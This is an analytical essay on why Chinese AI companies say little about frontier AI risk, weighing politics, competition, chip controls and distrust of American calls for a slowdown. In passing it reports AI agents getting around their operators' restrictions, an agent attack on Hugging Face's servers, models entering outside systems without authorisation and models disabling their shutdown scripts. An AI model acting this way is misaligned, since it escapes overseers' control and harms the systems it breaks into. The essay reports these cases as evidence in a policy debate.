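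These events are well documented, but any effect on what AI executives say is inferred. The authorities had other reasons for acting against these companies, including financial risk and market power. Beijing has also treated AI developers much more gently. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider called its approach to them "live and let live" and contrasted it with the treatment of Ma, Didi and the tutoring companies. In February 2025, Xi Jinping invited Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, which suggested that relations had improved. But executives may remember Ma's example for years, so the lack of a new crackdown doesn't show that they feel free to speak.

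The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Such limits would make it harder for Chinese engineers to meet foreign safety researchers. However, the reported aim was to protect people and technology, and neither report describes a ban on talking about AI risk.

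The state also owns part of some companies. Graylin writes that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups. Firms planning to expand abroad often resist, because state ownership can count against them there. In 2021, a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the CAC, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its directors. Such a shareholder could influence what a company says in public, but there is no public evidence that one has told a developer to stay silent about frontier risk.

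The government itself often discusses AI risks in public. In February and March 2026, several agencies warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about the agent, and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. In September, the minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" but insisted that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

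Academics, including the legal scholars, also discuss extreme risks openly. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University warned in a lecture published in March 2026 that the threat of misuse involving weapons of mass destruction had risen from low to medium, and that deception by models was becoming more prominent. Academics can evidently say things that company executives seldom do, and they have less at stake, since they do not need the CAC's approval to launch a product and do not risk alarming investors.

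### Xi's speech as permission to speak

One objection to the political explanation is that Xi has raised the subject himself. On 17 July 2026, he opened the World AI Conference with his first keynote in the event's nine-year history. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said China must "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". The translation is from ChinaTalk's essay *China's Mythos Moment*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

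By September, an executive could have given CNBC a safe answer that committed the company to nothing by quoting the president. Five companies still declined to comment, so fear of mentioning AI risk is a poor explanation for their refusal.

The speech gave companies less clear guidance than it might appear to. Most of the tasks Xi listed in that passage are for the state. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy has also meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology, and she is not sure that the leadership shares foreign researchers' worries about models with the wrong goals. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interprets much of the speech as addressed to foreign audiences, particularly in developing countries.

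Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the conference, described officials using careful language that companies would have to interpret and might benefit from following. Two months earlier, a guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* had said that the government believed it needed to think AI safety through but had not made up its mind. Executives unsure where policy would settle had a good reason to wait.

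Even a clear invitation to discuss risk would not have extended to supporting a slowdown. Xi also promoted open-source AI in the speech, and in September the Foreign Ministry and the state press attacked the American proposals. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* summarises Schaefer's view that China takes the risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. A Chinese executive who endorsed pacing would come close to publicly accepting that idea.

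Eric Xu's remarks show that an executive at a politically sensitive company could take the warnings seriously in public. But he concluded that Chinese companies should speed up, which did not contradict official policy, so his remarks don't show whether he would have felt free to argue for slowing down.

Politics explains the missing test results less well. A company could publish how often its model helped with dangerous biological questions without contradicting Xi's speech or Framework 3.0. Zhipu cited the risk of misuse when it staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot publicly described its limits on hacking in October. Neither company is known to have got into trouble for it. Xi's speech may have made such statements easier, since both came after it, but Moonshot was also responding to outside criticism and faced new export controls. The clearest evidence of a legal limit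 on disclosure is Zhipu's withdrawal of its public ledger of software flaws, which is a narrower case.

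## Competition, scarce computing power and open models

A second explanation for the reticence is economic. A company that trails its American rivals, lacks chips and competes on price has little to gain from urging caution. It may not have encountered the dangers itself, and warnings bring in no revenue. How well this explanation works depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are.

### Measuring the gap

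Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months a Chinese or open-weight model takes to match the world's leading model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. It used a lenient test that counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples.

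That comparison is between open and closed models, although many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Epoch AI has also compared the United States and China directly and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American.

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and a model's chance of succeeding at a task depends on the difference between the two. CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, using nine benchmarks in five fields. It later judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

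UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent estimate for hacking, from October.

| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
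|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open model against the overall frontier | January to May 2026 | 4 months; 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models against the American frontier | Since 2023 | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | About 6 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | June 2026 | 4 months |
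| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates are closer to each other than their headlines suggest. The gap is probably four to eight months, and much of the variation comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek rated V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI rated it level with one about eight months old. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

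Developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public tests more easily than to tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind the private benchmark WeirdML, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that private testers may sometimes use outside hosting services that run Chinese models badly. Poor hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

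Stanford's AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). This seems to contradict the evidence above, but a small difference in score can represent several months of progress. Results for Kimi K3 are also mixed. The Wire China (2026) reports that the model displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a web design leaderboard within a day of its release, while UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind the best American models at hacking.

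It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. In January 2026, senior figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said that China had only a slim chance of catching up and blamed American export controls on chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which Beijing was reportedly about to allow. Their pessimism was therefore useful to them, though it may also have been sincere.

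Later measurements disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's general estimate for open models rose from 3 months to 4, and its October estimate for hacking is near the top of UK AISI's range. Given the differences in method, these changes are too small to establish a trend.

### How a gap could produce silence

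Suppose an American company is the first to build a model that can break into well-defended computers. Its staff see the first alarming test results, and if an agent escapes, it probably escapes from that company's servers. Journalists, customers and officials then ask the company what went wrong. When a Chinese company reaches a similar level several months later, the danger is already familiar, others have worked out some of the remedies, and nobody has asked the Chinese company to explain anything.

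Something like this happened in 2026. In April, UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed American models. The attack on Hugging Face in July began in an OpenAI test. Anthropic and OpenAI had to explain these results and incidents, while Chinese companies could watch. Eric Xu made a version of this argument when he suggested that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive the risk.

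The gap also affects what a company would gain from speaking. Companies that are behind will catch up if only the leaders slow down, but may stay behind if everyone does. A Chinese executive who endorsed a slowdown would invite questions about whether his own company would join, and one who attacked it would be arguing against something that might help his company. Executives can avoid both problems by saying nothing.

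Some Western companies behave similarly, which supports the economic explanation. Mistral is French, needs no approval from the Chinese regulator and faces no American chip embargo, but it received the same poor grade for information sharing as DeepSeek in the Future of Life Institute's July index. Like DeepSeek, it trails the American leaders and publishes its model weights. Musk fits the explanation less well, because he backed Amodei's call although xAI's safety grades are low. Being behind may be more likely to keep a company from publishing tests than to keep its founder from giving his opinion.

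### Why a few months offer little protection

A lag of four to eight months would bring Chinese models to the level of Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. According to ChinaTalk, Tang Jie of Zhipu told Musk on X in June that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year. The calculation is only a guide, since UK AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest American jumps in capability. Kimi K3 had not done so in July.

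Even so, Chinese models have become dangerous enough that their developers have risks to discuss. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay between when a security fix for the Firefox browser is published and when users receive the update. The model used the published fixes to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was also one of the more careful releases by a Chinese company.

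Waiting for an accident elsewhere is also a much worse strategy for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, because an open-weight developer cannot recall the weights after release. It has to find the danger before then, and lessons from an American accident help only if it learns them in time.

UK AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A Chinese company could also use those months to put its own unreleased model through the tests whose results had just alarmed the Americans. Being behind makes this easier because the company knows what to look for.

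The economic argument therefore explains why Chinese companies were not the first to raise the alarm, but it is a weaker explanation for their continued silence, especially since DeepSeek had already seen its agents get around restrictions during training and Moonshot had faced questions about Kimi's safeguards.

### Whether chip controls reduce safety testing

The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Graylin and colleagues report that engineers at the July conference in Shanghai put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading international ones. One engineer called them "less than H100", referring to an Nvidia chip from 2022. Graylin and colleagues also report that companies still train their best models largely on newer Nvidia chips, which they access through partners outside China. Moonshot has allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia.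 Zhipu, however, has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips.

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by linking as many as 8,192 of them into a system that works like one large computer. This helps with training but does much less to lower the cost of answering users' questions. Engineers also have to adapt their models to Chinese chips, which takes time away from other work.

Graylin's contacts said the controls left laboratories too little computing power for safety tests, and several argued that Washington would allow them more if it really cared about safety. But he reported no figures for what Chinese laboratories spend on testing.

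UK AISI's figures allow a rough estimate of what its tests cost. One attempt at its simulated network attack could use 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At advertised prices, an attempt of that length cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the ten attempts UK AISI made with each model cost about $460 and $12. The 70 short tasks, with five attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, add at most 875 million tokens.

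Training takes far more computing power than testing. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a July 2025 model that uses 22 billion parameters at a time, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Running a model takes roughly two calculations per active parameter for each token. Running both of UK AISI's test sets, a total of 1.875 billion tokens, on Qwen3-235B would therefore take about 8 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or less than 0.002% of the training total. A testing programme a hundred times larger would still take less than 0.2%.

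This leaves out the work of designing the tests, and biological tests need specialists whose time is expensive. A careful developer would also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and repeat the work for each new version. Some safety research, such as large experiments on how models work inside, needs far more computing power than a test does, and a chip shortage could seriously restrict it. But a chip shortage is a poor reason for having no hacking results at all, since Zhipu had enough computing power to test GLM-5.2's coding.

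More chips would not necessarily lead to more testing either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used over 100 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek used to train V3.2, though it labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative. Yet xAI's July grade for risk assessment was barely better than DeepSeek's. The chip controls probably make Chinese developers more reluctant to devote resources to safety, but xAI's example suggests that developers' priorities matter more.

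### Prices, foreign customers and shareholders

Chinese models sell partly because they are cheap. UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. These comparisons somewhat overstate the Chinese models' price advantage, because Anthropic's flagships are expensive. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and cost up to 41% more on the other two.

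A company that competes on price has less money for work that customers cannot see. It also has a reason to avoid safeguards that make a model slower or more likely to refuse legitimate requests, particularly in coding. These pressures do not prove that any Chinese company has cut its safety budget to lower its prices.

Graylin and colleagues report that text assistants earn little in China, although people there do pay for video generation. Foreign demand for running Chinese models has become the main source of growth. Competition has also reduced the number of models. The Shanghai conference exhibited more than 100 in 2025 and far fewer in 2026.

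Chinese companies also tend to describe their technology in more practical terms. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company with this view may see less reason to talk about human extinction. Zhipu, whose stated aim is superintelligence, is an exception.

Shareholders give founders another reason to be careful about what they say. CAISI reports that Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, about 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. That price makes sense only if investors expect extraordinary growth, and a founder who said that the industry should slow down would contradict that expectation.

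Moonshot may soon be in the same position. It was preparing to list in Hong Kong, and its annualised revenue had grown from about $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in NDTV's *Chinese AI Innovations Like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion and judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produce it. Moonshot earns less than a two-hundredth as much with a product that can do much of the same work, so its obvious priority is to win customers.

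American companies also have investors, but Amodei and Altman still called for a slowdown. That was easier for them because their companies had far larger revenues and a lead to protect. Foreign customers may also push Chinese developers to be more open about risk, since a bank or hospital abroad has good reason to ask how a model was tested. Zhipu and Moonshot both need such customers, and they have taken two of the clearest precautions of any Chinese developer.

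### Giving models away

Publishing a model's weights attracts users, although it lets anyone run the model without paying its developer. A business can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work and rely on it not to change or disappear. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, some of them on their own computers because it ran faster there than on public services. Users who run the model themselves also supply their own computing power, which helps a developer short of chips.

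Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. A hospital that takes months to install updates would gain little from a free model that finds its weaknesses.

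Chinese developers may not keep releasing their models openly. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider notes that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot have no business like Nvidia's, which sells more chips when good models are free. He believes their leaders are sincerely committed to openness, but they need income to train the next model, and some Chinese developers have already begun to keep models closed. Moonshot took a middle course with Kimi K3, publishing its weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

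For now, publishing weights is the main way several of these companies attract foreign users. A rule that delayed publication until a model had passed dangerous-capability tests would hurt them more than Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell access to their models and can add safeguards after release. American policy puts little pressure on the Chinese companies to accept such a rule. The Next Web notes that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly does not cover open models.

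### Possible limits on exports

Pressure could instead come from the Chinese government. On 7 July 2026, Reuters, as quoted by ChinaTalk, reported that regulators were considering "potentially restricting overseas access to China's most advanced AI models". Future models might be available only inside China, or not released to the public. The Financial Times also reported that month on possible tighter export controls.

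Ten days later, Xi told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Laboratory leaders there told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their weights, and that Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed was purely commercial.

Graylin and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile these accounts. Officials may not have told the laboratories yet, parts of the government may disagree, or the planned restriction may be narrower than a general move to closed weights. Later events fit the last explanation best. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Zhipu published those of GLM-5.3, and October's draft export rules single out hacking tools. But the laboratory leaders also had a commercial reason to assure foreign users that their models would stay available.

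ChinaTalk's staff disagreed about what would happen when a Chinese company matched Mythos. Schneider put the chance at 65% that ministries and trusted companies would get access first. He argued that the government's benefits from openness are spread thinly, while the security services would bear the harm directly and do not want to give everyone hacking tools. His colleague Irene Zhang leaned towards expecting the state to keep the model to itself.

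Such limits would make it riskier to announce an alarming test result, because a developer whose growth depends on selling abroad could lose its foreign customers. Moonshot risked less by discussing the danger in October, since it had already weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking abilities.

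## Distrust of the warnings, and Chinese views of the risk

A third explanation for the reticence is that Chinese developers do not believe the warnings. They may distrust the people giving them or think the danger is exaggerated. These doubts are separate, since an executive could accept that AI agents might escape control and still suspect Amodei of using that danger against his Chinese competitors.

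Nearly all the evidence for either doubt comes from officials, newspapers and academics. Little comes from the nine developers beyond one DeepSeek engineer's expressed distrust of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who attributes the companies' silence to distrust has to assume that their executives largely share the views expressed in the Chinese press.

### What Amodei asks for

Amodei wants to slow down without letting China catch up. In his September essay, he writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

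The size of the American lead limits how much slowing Amodei will accept. If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on caution before Chinese projects that have not slowed overtake them. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, along with Amodei's conclusion that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", since a larger lead gives them more time.

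In his essay about safety, Amodei asked policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on chip smuggling, and to prevent "unauthorized distillation by companies in authoritarian countries", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this with their own models, but American companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

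In his November sequel, Amodei summarised the third step of his plan as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

He had already said in an interview with ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward, and basically nothing would stop them. Anthropic has argued in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by acting against distillation and the evasion of export controls. In July 2026, two months before the essay, the company was already calling for tighter controls and accusing Chinese rivals of closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic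 calls for extending lead*).

Amodei probably did not invent a safety scare in September to justify the controls, since he had already been asking for them openly. But his earlier requests also show that Anthropic would want the controls even if nobody slowed down. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was more committed to the controls than to the slowdown.

### The replies from Beijing

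Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry made his remark about fearmongering on 14 September. According to Global Times, he was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the question also covered the calls to slow down. In either case, Guo may have been objecting to fear of China more than to fear of AI. That would fit with Framework 3.0, which was released the same day and warns about recursive self-improvement.

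China Daily's editorial that day argued that Washington was extending its restrictions from hardware to software because its curbs on chips had failed. It compared the proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as The Straits Times reported. The comparison is only partly fair, because Amodei invites China in his third step and says the steps need not happen strictly in order. But in his plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on the standards among themselves, and China would presumably have to accept or reject the result. The editorial also supported the planned talks between the two governments and said they should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

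A Global Times editorial accused Amodei of waging a "silent AI Cold War", which it called hypocritical and short-sighted. Amodei himself fears losing control of AI. According to Mint, the editorial argued that shutting China out of global AI innovation would raise that risk.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article the same weekend as Amodei's essay in a magazine run by an organisation under the CAC. He wrote that some countries invoke national security to restrict other countries' access to advanced technology, and called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between major powers. The Insider, summarising The Washington Post, presents this as a reply to the slowdown proposal. But the passage it quotes mentions only restrictions on technology, and Chen had probably finished the article before Amodei's essay appeared. The article is better evidence of how the security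 ministry already saw American policy than of how it reacted to Amodei.

### Self-interest and truth

Global Times published the fullest case against the American executives' motives on 18 September. It noted that Amodei's essay had appeared the day after news that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, perhaps raising $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like "responsible leadership".

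The timing of the share sale is weak evidence for Zhang's theory, though the theory might still be right. A company about to sell shares does not normally tell investors that systems like its own might soon take over the internet, so an equally simple theory would predict that Amodei would stay quiet until the sale was over.

Anthropic's spending is stronger evidence. The newspaper listed a $35 billion computing deal with Lambda, a $45 billion deal with Nscale, payments of about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, and more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years. A company that buys this much computing power clearly expects to keep building larger models. Amodei never said otherwise, since pacing as he defines it does not mean halting progress. But the contracts suggest he has a fairly modest slowdown in mind.

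Liu Dian of Fudan University made the more serious argument, that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than smaller ones. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", the economists' term for an industry shaping the rules to suit itself. Liu is right that compliance costs tend to favour big companies. But the most concrete of Amodei's later proposals, the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would mainly restrict the leading companies, and those that learn from their published models would have less to lose.

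Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, predicted in September that no company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said, according to Qi. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, and Altman said OpenAI's slower development had hurt its competitive position. These announcements are some evidence against Ma's prediction, but they come from the companies themselves.

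Experts interviewed by Qi went further and argued that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who oppose one are both trying to contain China. They have a point, since Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead. But their theory about motives is impossible to test, because it treats both support for a slowdown and opposition to one as evidence of hostility to China.

A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what Anthropic stood to gain from discussing it, and METR independently examined the agents' behaviour. The state press accepts much of this evidence. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) lists four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems without authorisation during tests. The article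 also mentions OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking. Chen takes such disclosures as a sign that advanced AI is beginning to exceed the limits its developers intended, which is close to what Amodei says.

Distrust of Amodei is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the danger, though a better one to be wary of the remedy he proposes.

### What China would gain by joining

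Even if Chinese leaders believed Amodei was entirely sincere, his proposal would offer China almost nothing unless they already shared his fears. A slowdown by the Americans alone would help Chinese companies catch up. If China joined, its companies would stay behind and still be unable to buy the best chips. In return, China would get a lower risk of a catastrophic accident, which matters very little to a government that does not think such an accident is likely.

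Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what would happen if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

China might gain less from refusing than this suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Chinese companies learn from American companies by distilling their models, copying methods that have already worked, and hiring people who know those methods or reading their work. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

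These figures depend on uncertain estimates of how much Chinese companies gain from following American ones. If they are roughly right, China could not simply overtake a cautious United States. But the article also concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China, which would give Washington less reason to offer China anything in return for joining one.

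Another obstacle is that nobody has said how far ahead the United States must be before it can comfortably slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington, and none had a clear answer. Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to measurement. People fear that China will catch up because of its electricity, data and returning researchers, but none of these makes up for its shortage of advanced chips. Fewer researchers have also returned than famous examples suggest. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

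If Qian is right, the United States could keep tightening its controls and never feel able to slow down. Chinese officials would then face the restrictions without ever seeing the slowdown that was supposed to justify them.

Anthropic argues that a larger lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. The Cold War suggests otherwise. The Soviet Union entered the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei's essay mentions, as it was approaching parity with the United States in long-range missiles. Still, a country that is clearly behind may be more willing to accept limits on both sides.

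The language used by Anthropic's CEO may also make agreement harder. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects to terms such as "grave danger" and "militarily existential". He cites a study that found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He acknowledges that the study did not cover political leaders, who would do the negotiating.

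Some Western writers also doubt the claim about China that the plan depends on. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination. He also finds a tension in the essay, because he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

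### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese scientists and advisers debated the American proposals more directly at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published their new essays. Three universities from Hong Kong, mainland China and Singapore organised the forum.

Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and belongs to China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He did not think regulators should hold back progress because of any single worry, but he would allow restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

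That is a large exception, because Amodei most fears systems that escape their limits and pursue goals nobody gave them. Gao and Amodei disagree mainly about whether to restrict particular systems or the pace of the whole field, and Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement falls somewhere between the two.

Gao's approach depends on developers knowing in advance which systems are dangerous. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, cautioned that they may not know when a model will cross the limits set for it. He also said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Xue did not support a slowdown either, and put more weight on continuous attention to how models behave. Still, his caution is one of the better arguments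 for slowing down, because restrictions aimed only at dangerous systems will come too late if nobody can identify those systems beforehand.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people have built, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He wanted it governed like civil aviation, where strict safety rules and mandatory incident reporting have not prevented innovation.

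The comparison with aviation supports more caution than Gong seems to intend. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and regulators can ground a whole fleet after a crash. Similar rules for AI would delay releases and might sometimes stop them. No published Chinese rule yet requires comparable tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. Relying on market forces is also odd, since commercial pressure gives companies a reason to release models sooner. Gong's suspicion of vested interests is reasonable, but it applies equally to a company that wants to go faster.

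None of the three denied that advanced AI could be dangerous. They agreed with much of what the Americans said about the problem but rejected the Americans' proposed solution. They had also thought about the problem more carefully than the September editorials suggested.

### AI as a tool

Other Chinese experts expect a different kind of AI. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories were aiming for software that can do human work. Such software might disrupt jobs or make mistakes, but its developers need not expect it to resist its owners.

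According to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, many Americans imagine a race with one winner, whereas Chinese leaders assume that their industry would soon catch up, as it did with smartphones and electric cars, even if the United States got there first. At a conference in January, the computer scientist Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States but which Chinese companies used to build world-class products such as WeChat. He called AI a tool that Chinese ingenuity would use to the full, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.

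This view makes the American sense of emergency look misplaced. If second place is comfortable, a few months' lead matters little, and there is no decisive moment to slow down for. But the view is about competition and doesn't address whether people can control AI. Unlike the internet, which had no goals of its own, DeepSeek's agents have tried to get around their operators.

Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, also voiced doubts at the World AI Conference in July. He has argued for years that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, will not produce general intelligence by themselves. Someone who holds that view has good reason to think fears of superintelligence are premature. The view is less reassuring about the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out did not need general intelligence to break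 into another company's servers.

### The cultural explanation

*The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times, looks to culture and political habits to explain the difference. It says that for many people in China the American warnings "feel remote and distinctly Western". According to its summary, Chinese culture tends to regard AI as part of nature and not as a destructive force. The article also suggests that Beijing would respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible.

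The political part of this explanation is more convincing than the cultural part, because people who expect the state to step in have less reason to ask companies to restrain themselves.

However, shutting AI systems down is a poor plan for these dangers. Chinese authorities can shut down only the computers they can reach, and copies of China's open-weight models run all over the world. TC260's own framework also describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down.

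Culture is an even weaker explanation, because China's own leadership has voiced concern about AI. Premier Li Qiang told business leaders in Dalian in June that "we cannot ignore increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", as reported in The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. He added that the consequences could be serious if governance failed to keep up. President Trump, meanwhile, called the same fears a hoax, so dismissing them is not unique to China. Attitudes vary so much within each country that nationality is a poor guide to any one person's views.

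### Chinese scientists who share the concern

Within China, the clearest difference is between scientists and officials. SemiAnalysis reviewed 102 texts from the Chinese debate and found that 86% of those by technical scientists discussed frontier risk, compared with 23% of those by serving officials. Culture and the political system can't explain a gap that large, because the two groups share both.

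The review is only a rough measure of opinion, because people can discuss a risk without fearing it and a prolific author may be counted several times. Officials also write about budgets, industry and diplomacy, so they have more occasions to write about AI without mentioning loss of control. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that the people in China who know the technology best are often the most interested in its extreme risks.

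Several Chinese researchers raised the issue long before the current dispute. Zeng Yi signed the 2023 statement on extinction and wrote about the dangers of advanced AI again in an April 2026 editorial. The editorial appeared five months before Amodei's essay, so his concern is hard to dismiss as a repetition of an American company's marketing.

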